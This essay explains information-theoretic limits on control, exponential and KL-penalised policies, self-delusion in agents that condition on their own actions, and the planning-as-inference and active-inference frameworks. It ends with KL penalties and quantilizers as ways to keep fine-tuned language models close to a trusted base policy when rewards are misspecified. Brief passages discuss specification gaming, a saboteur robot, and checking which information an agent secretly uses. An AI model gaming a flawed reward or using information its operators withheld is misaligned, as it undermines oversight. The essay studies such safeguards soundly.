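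Even a threshold for each person treats a 4% chance of innocence and a 0.1% chance alike, because both fall below it. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that the size of the risk matters even when we judge an act by the facts. Suppose two people each kill someone who turns out to be innocent, one having accepted a 1% chance of this and the other a 40% chance. Lazar thinks the second killing is objectively worse, other things being equal, because it disrespects the victim more and does more to undermine the victim's security.

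## How much can an agent achieve with the information it has?

In the miners case, information about where the miners are can save at most one more life. Information theory gives more general limits on what an agent can achieve, based on how closely its actions track the state of the world.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the state of the world and A is the agent's action, then

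I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who has learned which action the agent took. Mutual information is also the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution of X and A and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when the action reveals nothing about the state.

The robot's first sensor reading lowers its entropy about the machine by 0.21 bits on average, so the mutual information between the machine and the reading is 0.21 bits. If the robot starts the machine on "clear" and leaves it off on "blocked", its action also has 0.21 bits of mutual information with the machine, because the action reveals the reading. If the robot always starts the machine, its action has no mutual information with it. A robot that does the opposite of the first, starting the machine only on "blocked", also has 0.21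 bits, because its action reveals the reading equally well.

No policy can get this robot above 0.21 bits, because its actions cannot reveal more about the state than its observations do.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how much entropy a controller can remove from a system. They compared controllers that respond to a measurement with controllers that act without looking. A policy of the second kind is called blind, and its actions have no mutual information with the state. Let X be the state before the agent acts and X′ the state afterwards. Then

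H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where B is the most entropy that a blind policy could remove with the same available actions, from any starting distribution.

The original proof treated the agent and its surroundings as a closed physical system whose total entropy stays constant. A later proof, which Touchette and Lloyd (2004) gave in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, needs no physics:

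1. Take all the cases in which the agent chooses a particular action. Within these cases it does the same thing whatever the state, just as a blind policy would.
2. The entropy within these cases therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | A).
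4. The entropy removed is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | A) + B, which is I(X; A) + B.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, an agent tries to make a hidden bit zero by either flipping it or leaving it alone. The bit is equally likely to start as zero or one. Flipping only swaps these probabilities, so a blind policy can't remove any entropy and B is 0. An agent that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is one, which removes the whole bit of entropy. If the agent misreads the bit 10% of the time, the final bit is one 10% of the time, and its entropy is 0.47 bits.

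| Agent's view of the bit | Chance of ending at zero | Entropy removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Perfect | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In each row the agent removes as much entropy as the theorem allows, but an agent can also do much worse. Suppose the hidden bit is zero 95% of the time, and the agent flips it whenever its 90% reliable sensor reads "one". Its actions have 0.12 bits of mutual information with the bit's initial value, but the final bit is one 10% of the time instead of 5%, so its entropy rises by 0.18 bits. The agent should have left the bit alone, because even after a "one" reading the bit is still probably zero.

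### Can one bit of information remove more than one bit of entropy?

Each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B, the most a blind policy could remove given the most favourable starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd summarised this as at most one bit more than the controller could remove without looking, which is right only if "without looking" refers to B. One bit of information can let an agent remove far more than one bit beyond what a blind policy could remove in the agent's actual situation.

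Suppose a cart is equally likely to be at any of 2,048 positions, half of them in the left hall and half in the right, so its position has 11 bits of entropy. An agent can pull the cart to a dock only by choosing the correct hall, and a wrong choice leaves the cart where it is. An agent with no information about the cart's position gets it to the dock half the time, which lowers the entropy by 5 bits, to 6. An agent that knows only which hall the cart is in always gets it to the dock and removes all 11 bits, so one bit of information lets it remove 6 more bits of entropy than the blind agent.

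The theorem still holds, because B, the most a blind agent can remove from any starting distribution, is 10 bits here. If the cart had started somewhere in the left hall, a blind agent could have pulled left and removed all 10 bits. Adding the 1 bit of mutual information gives 11, exactly what the informed agent removes. The 2004 paper makes the maximum over starting distributions explicit, and the proof depends on it because knowing the agent's action changes the distribution that the action works on.

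B can also be negative, because some systems become less predictable whatever a blind agent does. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x) and behaves chaotically for some values of r. A controller tries to hold x near a target by slightly changing r. With r near 3.78, a small range of possible values of x grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. The controller therefore has to gather at least 0.59 bits per step to stop its uncertainty from growing. To keep x within a given interval, it has to measure x to within about two thirds of that interval.

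Touchette and Lloyd tested this limit on about 10,000 simulated trajectories for each of several targets. The controller came close to the limit when its sensor reported which of several equal cells x was in, but did noticeably worse when the sensor added Gaussian noise.

### From low entropy to a goal

The amount of entropy an agent removes is often a poor measure of its success. If the aim is to set the hidden bit to zero, an agent that always sets it to one fails, yet it removes as much entropy as an agent that always sets it to zero. Some goals require more entropy. A card-shuffling machine should make every order of the deck equally likely, and a good poker player has to be unpredictable about when to bluff. Touchette and Lloyd recognised that control takes more than limiting entropy, and in 2004 they mentioned distance from a target distribution as an alternative measure. *Information-theoretic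 formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to the broad class of convex cost functions.

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, suggested in *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* that a fellow might extend the theorem to several time steps, or to changes in utility. In 2026, one of its fellows proved a version for agents that aim at a goal distribution g over outcomes. For each state x, let pₓ be the distribution of outcomes that the agent's policy produces in that state. The policy's loss is the average relative entropy between the goal and these distributions:

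D(policy) = Σ P(x) H(g, pₓ)

Now compare the agent with the best blind policy, the one with the lowest loss. The theorem has the form

D(best blind) − D(policy) ≤ I(X; A) + K√D(policy)

where K depends on the probabilities of the states. The last term is a correction that the entropy theorem doesn't need. It disappears if the agent reaches its goal exactly, in which case its mutual information with the state must be at least the loss of the best blind policy.

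The first example is an agent that has to go out on a day when rain is as likely as not. It succeeds if it takes an umbrella in the rain or goes out without one in dry weather. Staying at home counts as failure. The goal is certain success, so the loss in each kind of weather is minus the logarithm of the chance of success. If the agent can't observe the weather, its best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella succeeds just as often overall, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds in dry weather. This measure therefore differs from expected utility, which would rate the two policies equally if every success had the same value.

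Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time in both kinds of weather. Its loss is 0.0145 bits, an improvement of 0.986 bits over the coin. With two equally likely states, K can be 1.84, which makes the correction 0.22 bits. The agent's actions must therefore have at least 0.76 bits of mutual information with the weather. This bound is somewhat loose, since the true minimum is 0.92 bits. But some correction is necessary, because the uncorrected bound of 0.986 bits is higher than the true minimum.

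The original theorem gives no useful bound here. A blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, so its outcome has zero entropy. It removes the full bit of entropy in the weather, while an agent that succeeds 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits.

The second example is a service with six possible faults and five available repairs. Suppose the faults are equally likely, four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth repair fixes the remaining two. How much must an agent know about the fault if it always picks a repair that works? The best blind policy chooses the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is

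(4/6) log₂ 6 + (2/6) log₂ 3 ≈ 2.25 bits

The agent therefore needs at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault, and in this case 2.25 bits is enough. We can calculate this from the faults and repairs, without examining the agent. The entropy theorem guarantees only that the agent needs at least 0.26 bits, because the theorem also covers a blind agent that removes 2.32 bits of entropy by failing every time. This happens when the agent applies the first repair and the fault is always one of the five that this repair can't fix.

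The 2026 result includes a method for finding the best blind policy when the answer is less obvious. It starts with every action equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of the actions that help most where the current policy does worst. In the fault example, each repair starts at 20%. The first adjustment produces the best blind policy by raising the fifth repair's probability to a third and lowering the others to a sixth each. The method converges for any goal whose outcomes the agent has some chance of bringing about in each state.

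An agent also needs information about how the world responds to its actions. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who initially treats all possible rules for how actions change the state as equally likely. They proved that learning an optimal deterministic policy gives the observer n log m bits of information about those rules, for any reward that isn't the same everywhere. This is because there are mⁿ possible policies, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be optimal. With ten states and four actions, the observer gains 20 bits.

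Those 20 bits needn't amount to a full model of the environment. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent versatile enough to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

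### Choosing well with a limited view

We can also fix the amount of information and ask how well an agent could do with it. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, studied this problem for human movement. Their example is a novice tennis player who swings at every ball in the same way, while an expert adjusts for spin. The expert's actions have more mutual information with the state of the ball. Suppose a player can manage at most C bits, and let J(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s. The problem is then to

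minimise the expected value of J(s, a), subject to I(S; A) ≤ C

The best policy has the form

p(a | s) ∝ p(a) × e^(−βJ(s, a))

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall, and β is a number that grows with C. With no capacity, the agent has to behave the same way in every state. As capacity grows, it can increasingly favour the lowest-cost action in the current state. The same formula appears when an agent is penalised for departing from a default policy, but here p(a) comes from the agent's own behaviour.

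For the hidden fair bit, let the cost equal the final bit, 0 or 1. With a cap of 0.53 bits, the success rate is then at most 90%, as in the table.

The robot's case shows that how an agent uses its bits can matter more than how many it has. Its sensor provides 0.21 bits but wrongly reads "clear" for 20% of blocked machines. We can compare this sensor with the best possible view that has the same mutual information.

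| Robot's view of the machine | Best expected utility if L = 20 | Best expected utility if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One reading from its sensor (0.21 bits) | 0.46 | 0 |
| The best possible 0.21-bit view | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Perfect (0.47 bits) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the best 0.21-bit view, the robot would leave about 19% of clear machines off but almost never start a blocked one. Its real sensor makes fewer mistakes about clear machines but far more about blocked ones, and those are more harmful. When the penalty for a jam is 100, the real sensor has no value on its own, despite providing the same number of bits. An engineer who wants a safer robot should therefore consider which errors a sensor makes as well as how much information it provides.

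A limited agent also tends to fall back on habit, because p(a) favours the actions it takes most often. Deng and Haith suggest that this explains why people's movements drift towards ones they have repeated. If the cost is the squared error and habitual movements follow a bell curve around a direction s₀, the average movement towards a target s is

(βs + εs₀) / (β + ε)

where ε is higher when the habit is more consistent. A lower capacity means a lower β, and so a stronger pull towards s₀.

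Deng and Haith expected repetition to pull reaches toward a frequent target more strongly in the non-dominant hand, because they assumed that hand has a lower capacity. To test this, they asked 28 people to reach for seven targets with each hand, and made the middle target appear in 70% of trials in the repetition blocks. They measured the slope of initial movement direction against target direction. Repetition reduced this slope by 0.072 for the non-dominant hand and 0.039 for the dominant hand.

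The paper also reanalysed an earlier study of 16 people and found that slow movements showed a bias but fast ones did not. The model predicts this difference because an early error is harder to correct in a fast movement and therefore has worse consequences. Both findings fit the theory, but the experiments didn't directly measure the mutual information limit of either hand, so some other difference between the hands could explain the first result.

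### What these limits leave open

These results limit what an agent can achieve, but they don't determine what it is permitted to do. Every policy satisfies the Touchette-Lloyd inequality, so even an agent that acts badly doesn't violate it. A robot that starts a machine after a "blocked" reading will find it clear 36% of the time. In those cases it succeeds by luck, against its own evidence. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over all the cases a policy might face.

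Harmful policies can satisfy the limits as easily as harmless ones. A saboteur's robot that starts only machines it thinks are blocked uses its 0.21 bits as fully as an honest operator's robot does. The 2026 theorem holds for any goal distribution, including one in which every machine jams. A better sensor would help the saboteur's robot cause more jams.

Mutual information also depends on how actions and states are correlated, not on what the agent believes. When a smear makes the second reading repeat the first, the second reading adds no mutual information, even if the robot's credence in a blockage falls from 2.3% to 0.49%. A thermostat's switch has mutual information with the room's temperature, although on most views a thermostat has no beliefs.

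The limits can still help someone check which information an agent is using. If operators think they have hidden the fault codes from a repair agent, but it picks a working repair every time, the agent must be getting 2.25 bits about the fault from somewhere. The operators would then have to find the source and decide whether the agent was allowed to use it.

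## Can choosing an action be treated as an entropy-based update?

Minimum relative entropy updating changes an agent's beliefs only as far as new information requires. An agent can choose actions similarly, by starting from a default policy, such as a habit or a rule from its designer, and departing from it only as far as the gain in utility justifies. The formula looks like Bayes' theorem with utility in place of evidence. But utility measures how good an outcome would be rather than what is true, so the formula may not support an action the way evidence supports a belief.

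### The exponential policy

Let p₀(a) be the probability of action a under the default policy, U(a) its expected utility, and q any policy the agent might adopt instead. Suppose that departing from the default costs the relative entropy between q and p₀, divided by a positive number β. The agent then chooses q to maximise

Σ q(a) U(a) − (1/β) H(q, p₀)

To find the best q, define a new policy p by multiplying each default probability by e^(βU(a)) and rescaling:

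p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) × e^(βU(a))

Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β) [log (p(a) / p₀(a)) + log Z]. If we substitute this into the quantity to be maximised, it becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) H(q, p)

The first term is the same for every q, and the relative entropy is zero only when q equals p, so p is the best policy.

Here is a case with three actions and β at 1.

| Action | Default | Utility | Default × e^utility | New policy |
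|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The expected utility rises from 1.10 to 1.53, and the relative entropy is 0.21 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). Subtracting the relative entropy from the expected utility leaves about 1.33. Always choosing B would raise the expected utility to 2, but the relative entropy would be 1.20 nats, leaving only 0.80.

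As β approaches zero, the agent keeps to its default, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. If an action's default probability is zero, it stays zero however useful the action is. For example, if the robot's default never includes taking a second sensor reading, no value of β will make it take one.

β also makes the scale of the utilities matter. In expected utility theory, multiplying every utility by ten changes nothing. Here it would raise the probability of B from 59% to over 99.9%, unless someone lowered β to match.

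Gottwald and Braun (2018) reach the same formula in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* by maximising expected utility under a cap on the average relative entropy. They also find that an agent that can choose its default does best when that default is its own average behaviour. This choice gives the policy that Deng and Haith used for people with a limited view of the world.

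### A model of limited deliberation

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun argue that departing from a default has a cost because thinking takes resources. An antelope that tried to work out every escape route before running would probably be eaten. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a decision as a change from the agent's initial choice probabilities to its final ones. It sets three requirements for the cost of narrowing down the possibilities: the cost should depend only on probability, the costs of successive steps should add up, and reaching a less probable result should cost more. Only a multiple of minus the logarithm of the probability meets all three, and this leads to the relative entropy in the formula.

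The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea that people settle for good enough options because their resources are limited, which he called bounded rationality. An old objection is that an agent that balanced utility against the effort of thinking would have to solve a harder problem than one that simply looked for the best action. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent tries options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one, so it never has to solve the harder problem. An observer can then use β to summarise how much the agent searched.

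In the example above, an agent that drew two actions from its default and kept the better one would choose A 45% of the time, B 51% and C 4%. That is fairly close to the exponential policy with β at 1. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two methods shrinks exponentially as β and the number of draws increase together. But in that limit both methods choose the best action almost every time, so the theorem is not very informative about agents that search only briefly.

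This account explains why an agent with little time achieves 1.53 rather than 2, but not why the agent should have started from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the default is bad, a short search through it will often produce a bad action.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, assume that whatever a system is more likely to do has a higher utility for it. With two further assumptions, utility becomes the logarithm of probability, apart from the choice of scale and zero. The same quantity then applies to both action and belief. If we fix the starting distribution and the utilities and solve for the final distribution, we get the exponential policy. If we fix the final distribution and solve for the starting one, we get the minimum relative entropy principle for estimation.

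A drawback of this unified treatment is that every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. If a robot usually starts blocked machines, the conversion gives it a utility function on which starting them is desirable. This only redescribes the robot's behaviour, so we can't use it to judge whether that behaviour is reasonable.

### The Bayesian control rule

So far the agent has known the expected utility of each action. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, consider an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Its designer has a list of possible environments, a prior over them, and an expert policy for each one. The designer wants a single agent whose behaviour departs as little as possible, on average, from that of the expert for the true environment. Relative entropy again measures the departure. The solution is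 the Bayesian control rule:

1. Draw an environment at random, according to the current credences.
2. Take the action that its expert would take.
3. Observe the result, and multiply the credence in each environment by the probability it gave to that result after that action.
4. Rescale the credences so that they sum to 1, and return to step 1.

If m stands for an environment, the probability of the next action is

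P(action) = Σ P(action | m, history) × P(m | past observations, do(past actions))

The procedure is a form of Thompson sampling, which could help the robot with the dogmatic prior. The "do" indicates that the agent treats only the results of its past actions, not the actions themselves, as evidence about the environment.

### Why an agent's own actions aren't evidence

Suppose the robot learns by copying technicians who can see inside the machines and start only the clear ones. When the robot watches a technician start a machine, it should become certain that the machine is clear. Now the robot is alone with a machine it can't see inside. It knows that technicians start 90% of machines, so it chooses to start this one with a probability of 90%. If it chooses to start the machine and then conditions on that choice as it would on a technician's, its credence in a blockage falls from 10% to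 zero, although it has learned nothing about the machine, and a guardrail that relied on this credence would approve every start.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In the technicians' data, the state of the machine influenced the choice, whereas the robot chose without knowing the state. To remove the error, the agent treats its action as an intervention, which means that it cuts the link from the hidden state to the action before updating. For a hidden state θ, an action a and an observed result o, the two methods differ by one factor:

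Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

One of their examples is a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Its credence that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. If it also counts its own pull as evidence, its credence rises to 33% despite the loss.

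Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for 20 rounds each time. The agent that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best lever in only one run. In another, it kept returning to a lever that paid out 5 times in 19 pulls. The agent that intervened was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run.

Intervening requires a causal model, because correlations alone don't show which way the influence runs. If pressing the start button cleared any blockage, the same method would correctly lead the robot to expect a clear machine after pressing it. The error also disappears when the agent can observe whatever guided the expert. A robot with a camera inside the machine would already know the machine's state, so it would infer nothing false from its own decision.

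Language models can make the same mistake. They learn to predict text written by people who often know things the model doesn't have access to, such as what is on today's menu. If a model guesses what is on the menu and then treats its guess as though an informed person had written it, it counts the guess as evidence that the guess is correct. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts first, an expert then shows what they would have done, and the model is penalised more the lower the probability it had assigned to the expert's action. The expert has to be available during training, because once the model acts differently from a recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

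The problem arises when a single probability model covers both actions and observations. Most work on decision-making avoids it without mentioning it. In expected utility theory, the agent chooses an action, and the action has no probability of its own, so the agent cannot condition on it.

### When does the rule converge?

Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the right expert if the list of environments is finite and includes the true one, and if the evidence against each wrong environment stays within a fixed distance of its average, whichever experts the agent follows. The last condition roughly means that no early accident can permanently change what the agent can learn.

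The remaining condition is that if two environments look the same under the correct expert's policy, their experts must recommend the same actions. Suppose two hypotheses agree about a building's corridors and disagree only about a basement that neither expert would enter. If one expert prefers the left corridor and the other prefers the right, the agent will never see evidence that favors either hypothesis, and it may alternate between the corridors forever.

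The condition about evidence is very strict if taken literally. Even with independent pulls of a single lever, the evidence's distance from its average tends to grow with the square root of the number of pulls. The rule can still work then, because the average evidence against a wrong hypothesis grows faster. In 1,000 simulated games with ten levers, the rule eventually did about as well as the Gittins index, a method that calculates in advance how much exploration is worth. The Gittins method did better early on but needed several hours of preparation. A simpler rule that explored at random found the best lever only 60% of the time.

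An agent that intervenes can also keep a false belief if it never tries the alternative. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The sun always rises, as its members expect, so they never have a reason to change their minds.

A more basic problem is that the rule can lead to bad choices before it converges. It imitates experts who know the answer, but the right action for an agent that doesn't know can be one that no expert would take. In the miners case, an expert who knew where the miners were would block that shaft, so an agent undecided between the shafts would block one of them at random. It would never leave both open, even though that saves more miners on average. Similarly, after one "clear" reading, the robot would start the machine 97.7% of the time,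 whether the loss from a jam is 20 or 100.

### Planning as inference

A bolder proposal is to plan by assuming success and inferring which actions probably led to it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable for success to the agent's model and sets the probability of success to e^reward, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. The agent then conditions on success and computes the probabilities of its actions. If the result of each action is certain, this gives the exponential policy.

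It goes wrong when chance is involved. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain. The other is a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is only 0.2. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives success probabilities of

Certain reward: e⁻² ≈ 0.135

Gamble: 0.3 × e⁰ + 0.7 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.313

If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent gambled, given success, is 0.313 / (0.313 + 0.135), or 70%. An agent that uses this posterior as its policy will gamble 70% of the time.

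The arithmetic and the conditioning are correct, but the result doesn't show which action an agent should take. It shows only that 70% of agents that succeeded would have gambled. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a lottery. Everyone who wins has bought a ticket, so an agent that assumes it will win should infer that it bought one, even if tickets are a terrible investment.

Conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about chance events as well as about its own action. Given that the agent gambles and succeeds, the probability that it won the gamble is 96% in the model, although the actual chance of winning is 30%. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the general pattern: conditioning on a goal favours futures in which the goal is reached by luck. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the odds,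 subject to a penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this optimism as an artefact of exact inference, with no value of its own.

Levine fixes this by holding the odds at their true values and letting only the policy change. Among the distributions it could produce by its own choices, the agent then looks for the one closest to the posterior in relative entropy. The gamble is now valued at its average reward of 0.2, and the agent takes it with probability e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e¹), or 31%. The choice is still random because the policy is exponential, and multiplying the rewards by β reduces that randomness.

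| Method | Chance of gambling if β = 1 | Chance of gambling if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on success | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| Hold the true odds fixed | 31% | 1.8% |
| Maximise expected utility | 0% | 0% |

Without the repair, a higher β makes the agent more reckless, because it comes to judge the gamble by its best possible outcome.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) puts a probability distribution over whole policies, without a success variable, and weights each policy by its expected return. If the weight is the exponential of that expected return, the agent again gambles 31% of the time.

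Others keep to inference but change what the agent optimises. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that the usual kinds of inference differ in how they weight certain entropy terms, and that planning has its own weights. They find that the kinds of inference previously used for planning are adequate only when chance plays a small part. Their correction removes the credit an agent would otherwise get for acting randomly, but it works for the gamble here only if the odds also stay fixed. If the agent can still shift the odds, subject to a penalty, it values the gamble at log(0.3e³ + 0.7e⁻¹), or 1.84, compared with 1 for the certain reward, and will now gamble every time.

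The mistake of conditioning on success comes from applying the exponential formula to the agent's beliefs, which makes good outcomes seem likelier. With a negative parameter, the same formula makes bad outcomes seem likelier, which can serve as a safeguard. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) uses this for agents whose model of the world may be wrong, and keeps it separate from the β that limits deliberation. Suppose a jam costs the robot 20 and the parameter for its beliefs is −0.1. The robot then treats its 2.3% credence in a blockage as if it were 16%. After allowing for the size of this shift, the formula values starting the machine at −0.52 instead of 0.52, so the robot waits even though it has no new evidence of a blockage.

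### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, also represents goals as probabilities. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that the agent has a distribution P(o) over the observations it "prefers" to make. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, which has two parts:

G = H(Q(o), P(o)) + expected entropy of the observation given the state

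Here Q(o) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe under the policy. The first part, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second part, called ambiguity, is high if the policy leads to states in which observations are unreliable. The agent chooses a policy with probability proportional to e^(−G), leaving aside terms for habit and for how well each policy fits past observations. This is the exponential policy again.

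Minimising risk differs from maximising expected reward. Suppose the preferred probabilities of the gamble's three outcomes are proportional to e^reward, and the agent always sees which outcome occurs, so there is no ambiguity. The agent then gambles 45% of the time, compared with 31% when it held the odds fixed and counted only rewards. It gambles more because it tries to match a whole distribution of outcomes and so also favours variety, and the gamble's outcome has 0.61 nats of entropy.

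Supporters value active inference because it gives the agent a reason to seek information. Approximately, both observations the agent prefers and observations that tell it about the state lower the score G. When a jam means a loss of 100, the robot's first sensor reading adds no expected utility by itself, but the information it provides still lowers G. That could help the robot get to the useful second reading. But G would also be lower for an informative reading that could never affect any decision.

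In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that the information-seeking terms don't by themselves make an agent a good planner. Ordinary inference over the whole future lets a plan rely on lucky states that the agent's actions can't produce. They therefore combine the information-seeking terms with Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's correction for planning. In three small grid worlds, the combination did better than versions that left out either part. In some of these worlds, sensing was useful only because it taught the agent about unknown features of its environment. The combined method found these sensing actions, but an earlier method that alternated between updating beliefs and updating the information-seeking terms did not.

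Active inference makes it especially important to keep beliefs and preferences apart. Some versions use separate distributions for predictions about the world and the agent's preferences, but Kiefer notes that others use a single model for both. In a single model, a high probability of a clear machine might come from a sensor reading or from the robot's goal of running machines. A guardrail that checks whether evidence supports an action must be able to distinguish these two sources.

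### Is a small departure from the default justified?

The exponential policy can be no better supported than the default, the utilities and the value of β used to compute it, even though it departs from the default only as far as the utilities make worthwhile.

Suppose the robot's default is to start 99% of machines. It has one "clear" reading, and a jam means a loss of 100, so starting has an expected utility of −1.31 and the robot should wait. With β at 1, the exponential policy lowers the probability of starting only to 96%. The relative entropy from the default is just 0.02 nats, but the robot loses 1.26 per machine on average. The evidence supports never starting, which has a relative entropy of 4.6 nats. With β at 10, the robot would start only about one machine in 5,000.

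Limited resources might excuse the robot for starting the machine if it had no time to think further, but they wouldn't make the action permissible, just as being in a hurry wouldn't permit the surgeon to operate without reading the notes. A small relative entropy means that the robot has kept close to its old behaviour. That counts in favour of the new policy only if somebody had good reason to accept the old one, as developers must assume when they keep a language model close to a base model.

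## Does staying close to a trusted policy keep an agent's actions justified?

Developers usually begin by training a language model, called the base model, to predict text, much of it written by people. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks answers to maths problems, or from a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. These rewards are imperfect, so developers often add a penalty for departing from the base model. They treat the base model as a trusted policy, meaning that they regard its behaviour as acceptable, and hope that a model close to it will be acceptable too.

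### The penalty as Bayesian inference

With a penalty of weight λ, training tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × H(trained, base)

where H is relative entropy and λ is 1/β in the notation of the exponential policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy is to produce only the output with the highest reward. A model trained to write stories would write the same one every time, even if the reward measured people's tastes perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is the exponential one, which multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales.

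Suppose the base model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 times, and its reward is 6.9λ higher than that of every other reply. The trained model should then give that reply about half the time, because e^6.9 is about 1,000.

Korbak and colleagues read the exponential formula as Bayes' theorem. The base model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the ideal trained model is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard method of searching for the closest approximation to a posterior that a given model can represent.

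This reading separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target is the base model with all swearing removed and the probabilities of all other outputs scaled up, as in conditionalisation. Developers can train a model towards that target, or leave the base model unchanged and redraw any output that contains a swear word. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence of these two methods to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the recipe works more because it keeps the model close to a target than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades a model's text, while a method that minimises relative entropy without reinforcement learning gets results comparable to the recipe's.

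But the "evidence" here is only the assumption that an output scores well. The posterior describes the base model's high-scoring outputs, and the score may be wrong. In studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, human raters agreed with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

The penalty also preserves less of the base model than one might expect. A trained model that drops half of the base model's outputs and doubles the probability of the rest has a relative entropy of only 0.69 nats from the base model. In the other direction, from base to trained, the relative entropy is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during training and found that a heavier penalty sharply reduced the relative entropy in the direction it targeted, while the relative entropy in the other direction fell much more slowly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the model can't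 represent the ideal posterior, a small λ pushes it back towards a narrow set of outputs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way of staying close to a trusted policy. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks from those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates the property that makes this attractive:

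quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ trusted policy's probability / q

If the trusted policy does harm once in 10,000 actions, a 1% quantilizer does harm at most once in 100. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%. The limit holds however badly the utility function is specified. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the general rule that a 1% quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the trusted policy's.

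Taylor also proved that this guarantee is the best available in one sense. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, if you know only that the trusted policy's expected loss is bounded, you can't do better than a quantilizer. The post adds that drawing N actions from the trusted policy and taking the best is simpler and works almost as well. When N is 100, the chance of harm in the example is again at most 1%.

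A limit on relative entropy is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts only the average logarithm of how much likelier actions become, while a quantilizer limits the increase for every action. A 1% quantilizer has a relative entropy of at most 4.6 nats from the trusted policy, but an agent bound only by that 4.6-nat limit could do harm 57% of the time.

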